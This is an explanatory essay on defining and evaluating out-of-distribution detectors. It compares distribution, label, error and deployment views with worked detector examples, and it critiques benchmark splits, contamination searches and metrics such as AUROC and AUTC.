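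A model can have several training distributions, because developers usually pretrain it on a broad corpus, fine-tune it on instructions with answers, and then train it further on people's preferences. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD for one stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, and as OOD for the model if it is OOD for some stage "operationally relevant to the task". For example, a coding instruction in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but not from fine-tuning. If the model fails, the problem is following instructions, which needs a different remedy from a lack of knowledge.

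This definition is a compromise between the views, since the task determines the reference and a distribution determines whether the input belongs. It covers some of Wang and colleagues' examples less well than others. In one, they want an agent to call a calculator to multiply twenty-digit numbers. Almost every such problem is absent from the training data, but so is almost every long sentence, and language models handle new sentences well. The agent needs a calculator because the model is likely to get the multiplication wrong.

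Outsiders have no representative sample of the pretraining data for many commercial models, so they cannot check whether an input is unlikely under the pretraining distribution. Agents add another difficulty because their actions affect what they encounter next. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore compares OOD robustness in such models to monitoring a dynamical system.

### Typos in a model with known training data

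Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem of undisclosed data by training a small language model themselves. The model read one character at a time, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain almost no typos. Typos were therefore OOD for this model, and the researchers could vary the share of words that had one.

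They measured the effect with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity using a few of several thousand learned features. Their score is

$$F(a)=\frac{\lVert a-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here a is the activity for one token, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and Dz is the activity reconstructed from the features. The symbol s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the share of that data on which feature i was active. The score rises when the reconstruction is poor or rare features are active. A feature active on 1 percent of the training data adds about 4.6 times its strength, while a feature active on half of the data adds nothing.

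When every word had a typo, the small model had nearly 30 percent more active features than on clean text, and the number rose almost in proportion to the share of typos. The researchers also put typos in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in only 5 percent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3 to 86.5 percent. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent, and to 68.8 percent with typos in three quarters of the words.

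The first few typos therefore lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy more than all the later ones combined. If its internal activity changes as steadily as the small model's did, a score like this could help detect a problem without indicating how many answers will be wrong.

The score needs no labels or stated purpose, so it is a fairly good example of a task-independent measure, but it still depends on a reference dataset. For Llama, Suresh and colleagues used an existing autoencoder trained on Llama's activity during a million chat conversations. An input with a high score is unusual compared with those chats, but may not be unusual in Llama's own training data.

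### Searching the training data directly

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a network to turn each piece of text into a vector, then compared these vectors with those of the test questions by cosine similarity.

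The researchers looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples from which a model could learn all it needs to solve the test question, even if the wording is different. High similarity alone was not enough, so a language model checked the closest candidates and a stronger one rechecked those it accepted. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard methods for removing test questions from training data, which mostly rely on shared wording, each caught at most 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

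The MBPP result is convincing because about 40 percent of the closest candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure of 75.9 percent is less certain. The single closest candidate was a duplicate for 28.4 percent of the problems, far more than the first judge's error rate of at most 5.5 percent would explain. But the researchers checked a hundred candidates per problem, and if the two judges together wrongly accepted about 1 percent of them, those errors would be enough to raise the figure from 28.4 to 75.9 percent. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates.

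They then tested whether duplicates matter by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles for which they had found no duplicates in the data they searched.

| Extra training | Accuracy on the other half of MuSR (%) | Accuracy on a related test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Newly written duplicates | 86.2 | 29.3 |
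| Most similar texts that were not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |

Training on duplicates of some puzzles improved accuracy on the other puzzles in the same set but not on the related test. This is weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer, because Olmo 3 already scored close to chance on the related test. For MBPP, duplicates did raise the score on a related test, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. In a more realistic mixture, with four duplicates of each chosen puzzle per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the other half of MuSR ended 10 to 11 percentage points higher than without duplicates.

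So a new question can be in-distribution in a sense that matters in practice, even if no training text contains its words. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this may not matter, since developers can try to include every common task in the training data instead of relying on OOD generalization. They accept this aim as valid but want developers to state that their tests no longer keep training and test data separate.

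### Familiar inputs and permitted inputs

Models like these support the label view and the deployment view in that their training data does not determine their task. Someone studying CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs could not learn from them that a user wants to classify only cats and dogs today. Similarly, the pet-door company has to decide whether its chatbot may write wedding poems, as it decided on the door's intended operating conditions when it wrote an operational design domain.

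But a user can name the classes perfectly and still get poor results. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) point out that CLIP does well on ordinary photographs but much worse on textures and satellite images, which may not resemble its training pairs. They call this "zero-shot shift". With textures as the in-distribution data, CLIP was very poor at recognizing when a texture belonged to an unlisted class, and a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images did much better. On the label view, every texture with a listed name is in-distribution, so the user would get no warning from that definition alone. A warning that CLIP has seen few images of this kind would be useful regardless of which texture names the user typed.

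A measure of unfamiliarity that does not depend on the task is therefore still useful, though the search of Olmo 3's data suggests it has limits. Cosine similarity helped to find candidate duplicates, since between 60 and 85 percent of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. But training on similar texts that were not duplicates did not help with MuSR, and the researchers had to ask what a model needs to learn to solve the question before they could distinguish these texts from duplicates.

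## How the choice of definition changes the design and testing of detectors

To compare two detectors, an engineer has to decide which of their flags were correct, and the answer depends on which of the four views the engineer adopts. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives 1,000 inputs: 800 familiar daylight photographs of cats and dogs, 150 shifted pictures of them (night photographs and cartoons), and 50 pictures of things from unseen classes. Detectors A and B check every input at fixed thresholds.

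| | Inputs | Classifier's errors | Flagged by A (errors among them) | Flagged by B (errors among them) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 40 | 40 (20) | 20 (15) |
| Shifted | 150 | 45 | 90 (35) | 20 (15) |
| Unseen classes | 50 | 50 | 40 (40) | 45 (45) |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 170 (95) | 85 (75) |

On the distribution view, a detector should flag the 200 shifted and unseen inputs. On the label view it should flag only the 50 unseen ones, and on the error view it should flag the 135 that the classifier gets wrong. The next table gives each detector's recall (the share of those inputs that it flags) and its false-alarm rate on all the others.

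| View | Recall of A | Recall of B | False alarms of A | False alarms of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 65% | 33% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Label | 80% | 90% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Error | 70% | 56% | 8.7% | 1.2% |

On the label view, detector B catches more out-of-distribution inputs than detector A and raises fewer false alarms. On the other two views, A catches more but also raises more false alarms, so which detector is better depends on how much false alarms matter.

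The counts don't give enough information to apply the deployment view. The pet door's domain includes night photographs but excludes cartoons, so its maker would have to know how many of A's 90 flags on shifted pictures were for night photographs and how many were for cartoons.

### The price of a mistake

Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed error and 1 for a needless flag (a flag on a correct answer). Detector A misses 40 errors and raises 75 needless flags, for a total penalty of 475. Detector B misses 60 and raises 10, for a total of 610. If both penalties are 1, A's total is 115 and B's is 70. The totals are equal when the penalty for a missed error is 3.25 times the penalty for a needless flag.

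A detector can score perfectly on the wrong target and still have a higher loss than an imperfect detector. One that flagged exactly the 200 shifted and unseen inputs would be perfect on the distribution view, but with errors weighted 10 to 1, its loss would be 505, higher than A's. A detector that was perfect on the label view would have a loss of 850 with that weighting and 85 with equal weights. Both losses are higher than B's, because B also catches some of the classifier's mistakes on cats and dogs.

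The density ratio that gives a detector the most power at a fixed false-alarm rate is also the best score for an engineer who minimizes the two error rates weighted by their costs, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes. The costs only move the threshold. On the error view the ideal score is instead r(x), the probability that the classifier is wrong about x. Flagging an input is worthwhile when

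$$r(x)>\frac{c_{flag}}{c_{flag}+c_{miss}}$$

where the two costs are those of a needless flag and a missed error. The threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent, at the 10-to-1 price and 50 percent at equal prices.

The classifier gets 30 percent of the 150 shifted pictures wrong, which lies between those thresholds. If a missed error counts ten times as much as a false alarm, flagging all the shifted pictures gives a total penalty of 105, and flagging none gives 450. If the two count equally, flagging all of them still gives 105, but flagging none gives only 45. So if the engineer has to treat the shifted pictures as a group, the distribution view leads to the lower penalty when missed errors count heavily, and the label view does when they don't.

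### Definitions inside benchmarks

Researchers rarely report the drawbacks of the definition they choose. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) observes that they usually fix the in-distribution and OOD data before the evaluation and compare methods on that division. The division implies a definition of OOD, even if the researchers don't state one.

In OpenOOD v1.5, a widely used benchmark, Zhang and colleagues chose the test sets by label. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, they removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, because these images overlapped in meaning with CIFAR-10's classes.

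They also divide the OOD sets into "near" and "far", but the words mean different things on different datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they sorted the sets by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for detectors", and detectors do worse on the near sets because of how the sets were chosen. On CIFAR-100, where the grouping did not depend on results, the largest softmax value did slightly better on the near sets (AUROC 0.803) than on the far ones (0.778).

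The benchmark's full-spectrum version also counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes as in-distribution. This change lowered most detectors' AUROC by more than 10 points. On the near sets for ImageNet, the AUROC of the softmax detector fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The added images make up slightly more than half of the in-distribution images, so the detector's AUROC for distinguishing the added images from new classes must have been about 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

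Zhang and colleagues consider it wrong to flag such images, partly because doing so wastes the classifier's ability to generalize. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2 to 54.4 percent when they added the shifted images, which implies that it labeled only about 35 percent of those images correctly. A detector that flagged all of them would therefore have been right about two times in three on the error view, although the full-spectrum test counts every flag as a mistake.

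Papers differ on whether images with covariate shift, such as restyled images of known classes, count as OOD. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests detectors on such images from OpenOOD and elsewhere, and counts them as OOD because they may make the network unreliable. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the full-spectrum rule and counts them as in-distribution. A detector that flagged more restyled images of known classes would do better in the first paper and worse in the second.

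*Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images in several visual styles, avoids this confusion by naming each test scenario and reporting its results separately. Images in a new style count as OOD in one scenario and in-distribution in another.

### Testing on outliers the engineer did not choose

A benchmark can also flatter a detector that has learned to recognize one particular set of outliers. Shafaei and colleagues designed their OD-test to prevent this by using three datasets:

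1. The engineer trains on the source dataset, which defines what is in-distribution.
2. The engineer uses a second dataset of outliers to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. The engineer measures accuracy on fresh source images mixed equally with outliers from a third dataset, which played no part in the first two steps.

For the pet photographs, one could set the threshold with airplanes and then test the detector on wolves. The researchers repeated the procedure for all 308 compatible triplets of their datasets and compared the results with ordinary two-dataset tests on 46 pairs.

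The two-dataset test generally overestimated a method's accuracy more when the method had more freedom to fit the known outliers. The clearest case was a network trained directly to separate the source images from the second dataset. It was nearly perfect on those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68 percent on the third, where guessing would score 50. On the higher-dimensional images, the methods' average accuracy ranged from 60 to 78 percent.

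Shafaei and colleagues hold a distribution view. They define the decision to reject an input separately from the prediction task, and say that even an unseen viewpoint of a known object violates the assumption that inputs come from the source distribution. But they recommend collections of datasets whose labels do not overlap, so most of their outliers are also OOD on the label view. The OD-test measures how well a detector copes with unexpected outliers, but would give little evidence of which definition the detector follows.

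OpenOOD v1.5 has a similar safeguard. Neither its validation outliers nor the outliers that some methods train on share classes with its test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD did not apply this rule to training outliers, and Zhang and colleagues say this turned detection into an ordinary classification problem for the methods that use them.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, but a detector in use has to apply one threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticize this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*.

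Papers often test each pair of datasets separately, and even their fixed-threshold metrics can use a different threshold for each pair. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of airplanes at a threshold of 0.8, while mistakenly flagging 1 percent of ordinary pets. To catch 95 percent of wolves, it needs a threshold of 0.4, which raises the false-alarm rate to 40 percent. A paper could report both false-alarm rates, but the detector can't achieve both results at a single threshold. At 0.8 it misses many of the wolves, and at 0.4 it flags 40 percent of ordinary pets whether or not any wolves appear.

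Whether this objection applies depends on which class a paper calls positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the detector's threshold to catch 95 percent of anomalous inputs, so each kind of anomaly gets its own threshold. Rozumnyi and colleagues set theirs to accept 95 percent of in-distribution images, so a given detector keeps the same threshold on every OOD set.

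The other objection is that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. If every in-distribution input scores 0.49 and every OOD input scores 0.51, the AUROC is 1, but raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.52 would make the detector miss every OOD input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. They plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves, so a lower AUTC is better. Two of their imaginary detectors have an AUROC of 1, but one has an AUTC of 0.05 and the other 0.43.

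The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average in-distribution score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average OOD score. The metric therefore reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\tfrac12\,\big(1+\bar{s}_{ID}-\bar{s}_{OOD}\big)$$

Since only the two averages matter, a detector that makes more mistakes can get a better AUTC. Suppose a second detector gives 90 percent of in-distribution inputs a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1, and does the reverse for OOD inputs. Its AUTC is 0.10, compared with 0.49 for the first detector, which scores everything 0.49 or 0.51. But the first detector makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, while the second misclassifies 10 percent of each kind of input at any threshold between 0 and 1. An engineer could also improve the first detector's AUTC just by spreading its scores further apart.

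Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC changes when the scores are transformed and that it weights both kinds of mistake equally. Their practical advice seems more valuable to me than the metric. They recommend setting one threshold, using in-distribution data or a separate set of outliers, and reporting both error rates at that threshold for every test set.

### Recent results and what they measure

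Most of the best-known recent results are based on the label view. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, the most accurate supervised classifier in their study, on 14 existing sets of OOD images for ImageNet and on their own set. For six of these sets, the table shows the best of 21 detectors and the share of OOD images it flagged at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| OOD images | Best detector | Flagged (%) |
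|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | ViM | 98.8 |
| OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis++ | 94.2 |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 81.2 |
| SSB-hard | ViM | 66.9 |
| Their own set | Mahalanobis++ | 35.0 |

Some of the lower figures are partly due to test sets that contain known objects. But the figures overstate performance in one respect, because the researchers chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, whereas an engineer has to choose one before knowing what data will arrive.

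That choice is risky because rankings change with the dataset and the network. In OpenOOD v1.5, a detector based on nearest neighbors had an AUROC of 0.906 on the near sets for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.753 for ASH. On the near sets for ImageNet, using a ResNet-50, ASH scored higher, with 0.782 compared with 0.711 for nearest neighbors. But ASH averaged 0.465, slightly worse than chance, in the results that *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports for the same near sets with a Swin-T, a type of vision transformer.

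*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 classifiers and found almost no correlation (0.04) between a classifier's accuracy and how well detectors worked on it, so a better classifier doesn't make the choice easier either. The paper measures how well detectors find OOD images separately from how well they find in-distribution errors, so readers can see results for the label view and part of the error view.

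*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, shows how much the evaluation of a detector depends on what it is meant to detect. On the distribution view, its detectors had almost no value, because their AUROCs at recognizing OOD materials were close to chance on average. The result held for two of them under three other ways of dividing the data, where the average AUROC stayed within about 0.05 of chance.

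*MOOD* then tested whether predictions become more accurate when a system withholds those with the highest OOD scores. Its measure is 1 if the system withholds the worst predictions first and 0 if it withholds predictions at random. Every detector it reported had a positive median, so on the error view each was at least somewhat useful in most settings. But a positive median can be small, and a detector with one may still have done worse than random in some settings.

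*Know When to Abstain* (2025) also follows the error view, and tests on mixtures of familiar and covariate-shifted inputs. It reports the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the measure that Jaeger and colleagues recommend, and a normalized version:

$$\mathrm{NAURC}=\frac{\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^*}{R-\mathrm{AURC}^*}$$

Here R is the classifier's error rate, and AURC* is the AURC of a score that ranks every error last. Suppose one classifier makes two errors in ten predictions and another makes only one. If both rank their errors last, their AURCs are 0.031 and 0.010, but both have a NAURC of 0. AURC helps a user choose a classifier and a detector together, while NAURC is better for comparing the detectors alone.

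Error detectors can fail on shifted inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. One test used cancer images from a hospital system that had not supplied the training data. As shifts became more severe, the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The paper concludes that such systems also need a better ranking of their predictions or a way to detect the shift.

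### Fitting the detector

The definition also determines which data an engineer should collect. On the distribution view, unlabeled photographs from P are enough. On the label view, the engineer wants images of the known classes in as many styles as possible, so that the detector learns to accept those classes in any style.

On the error view, the engineer needs held-back photographs with a record of which ones the classifier got wrong. The training photographs provide few errors because a network usually gets nearly all of them right. At the example's 5 percent error rate on familiar photographs, someone would have to label about 2,000 new ones to find 100 errors.

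The deployment view requires data from the conditions in which a detector will be used. *SABRE* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of choosing one detector on a benchmark and assuming it will remain the best elsewhere. Its system estimates the reliability of each of several detectors from a small labeled set collected where they will be deployed, then uses a limited number of them for each image.

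The data needed to calibrate a finished detector depends on the definition of out-of-distribution. Detector A flags 5 percent of the familiar photographs, which would satisfy an engineer who calibrated it on those alone. But if the shifted pictures also count as in-distribution, its false-alarm rate is 13.7 percent. An engineer who holds the label view would have to add shifted pictures to the calibration set and raise the threshold, and A would then probably catch fewer of the unseen classes.

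### Choosing the features

Shafaei and colleagues point out that the detector can use a different network from the classifier, which follows from their view that OOD detection is independent of the task. In their tests, several detectors worked better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although ResNets classified images better. On the error view, the engineer can also use a second network, but its score has to predict the mistakes of the classifier in use, since another classifier would make different mistakes.

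OpenOOD v1.5 includes only detectors for systems that already have a classifier and leaves out those based on generative models. Zhang and colleagues explain that generative methods have not been shown to work at the scale of ImageNet and are generally less competitive. Those reasons are sensible, but the exclusion means that a high leaderboard rank does not show that a detector beats the methods designed for unlabeled data.

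Features that help a detector on one task can cause errors on another. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors designed for classifiers on survival prediction, where a model estimates how a patient's risk of an event changes over time. Many of these detectors treat a large output as a sign of a familiar input, but in a survival model a large output can mean high risk. The model tended to predict higher risk for scans from different acquisition conditions, so the detector could rate these unfamiliar scans as more normal than the familiar ones.

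The type of shift also affects the choice of detector. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared detectors based on a classifier's confidence with detectors based on a language model's density estimates, using 14 pairs of English datasets. The two approaches behaved differently on semantic shift and on "background shift", the paper's name for a change in features that do not determine the label.

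### Training on outliers

An engineer can also train a classifier or detector on examples of unwanted inputs. Outlier exposure, which does this, reached an AUROC of 0.883 on the near sets for CIFAR-100 in OpenOOD v1.5, compared with about 0.81 for the best method trained without such images. On the far sets it scored 0.814, while G-ODIN, which used no outliers, scored 0.857. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage on the near sets to the training outliers, which resembled one of the two test sets.

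This supports training on outliers when the engineer knows which faults to expect, as with the camera's repair records. It also means that such a method's benchmark result depends partly on how closely the training outliers match the test outliers. On the label view, the training outliers must also exclude unusual pictures of known classes, or the classifier will learn to be unsure about night photographs of cats.

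### Setting the threshold and handling a flag

An engineer can set a threshold that keeps false alarms to a tolerable rate without using OOD data. A threshold that balances false alarms against misses does require OOD data, as Bomatter and colleagues note. It also requires weights for the two kinds of error, which should come from whoever bears the consequences, such as the hospital that has to review the scans or the owner of the pet door.

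The choice of detector can depend more on how many flags staff can check than on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose staff can check only 85 of the 1,000 inputs. They can check everything B flags and will find 75 errors. If they check 85 of A's 170 flags at random, they will find about 48 errors on average. B is then the better choice even when a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless flag, unless the engineer can raise A's threshold without losing many of the errors it catches.

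The staff also can't tell from a high score alone whether to clean the lens, add a class or correct the label, given the overlap that Jaziri and colleagues found between the scores of different kinds of OOD image. To help them, the engineer could run a second check on flagged inputs or record information such as the time and the camera's condition.

When a system acts continuously, the speed of detection matters too. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports how many steps each detector takes to raise an alarm, as well as its error rates. It calibrated the thresholds independently of the test, and nearly all the detectors raised alarms on about 4.9 percent of normal steps, which makes their delays comparable. One detector needed at least a thousand times as much computation as the simpler neural ones,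 which could rule it out on a small robot however accurate it is.

The choice between image detectors can also depend on computation and storage. Zhang and colleagues found that some methods take orders of magnitude longer than others on the same batch of images. Nearest-neighbor detectors must store features of the training images, which takes memory and could expose private data to an attacker.

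### What a report should state

A useful report on a detector would start with the scope of the shift, which is what Farquhar and Gal's template covers. It would then name the reference data, the kinds of unwanted input in the test, and why each kind should be flagged. "OOD detection on ImageNet" specifies none of these three. A reader could tell which result would count as a failure from a description such as "Flags photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand, and should accept drawings of known classes."

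The report should also list every set of outliers that the engineer used to train the detector, choose it or set its threshold, and indicate whether any of those outliers' classes appear in the test. It should give results for all the test sets at the same threshold, and the rule used to set that threshold. It can also include AUROC as a measure of ranking.

A table of counts like the one for A and B would be the most useful addition, because a single score limits readers to the author's definition. With separate counts for familiar inputs, shifted inputs and unseen classes, and the number of classifier errors in each group, readers can calculate results under the distribution, label and error views and decide how to weight the different errors. Readers who hold the deployment view also need the shifted group split into conditions inside and outside the approved domain.

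Counts also let readers judge how uncertain a result is. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that with 655 images, the sampling error in the share accepted is less than 3.9 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. With 50 images, the same formula gives a limit of about 14 points. Detector A caught 40 of the 50 inputs from unseen classes and detector B caught 45, so B's lead on the label view could easily be due to chance.
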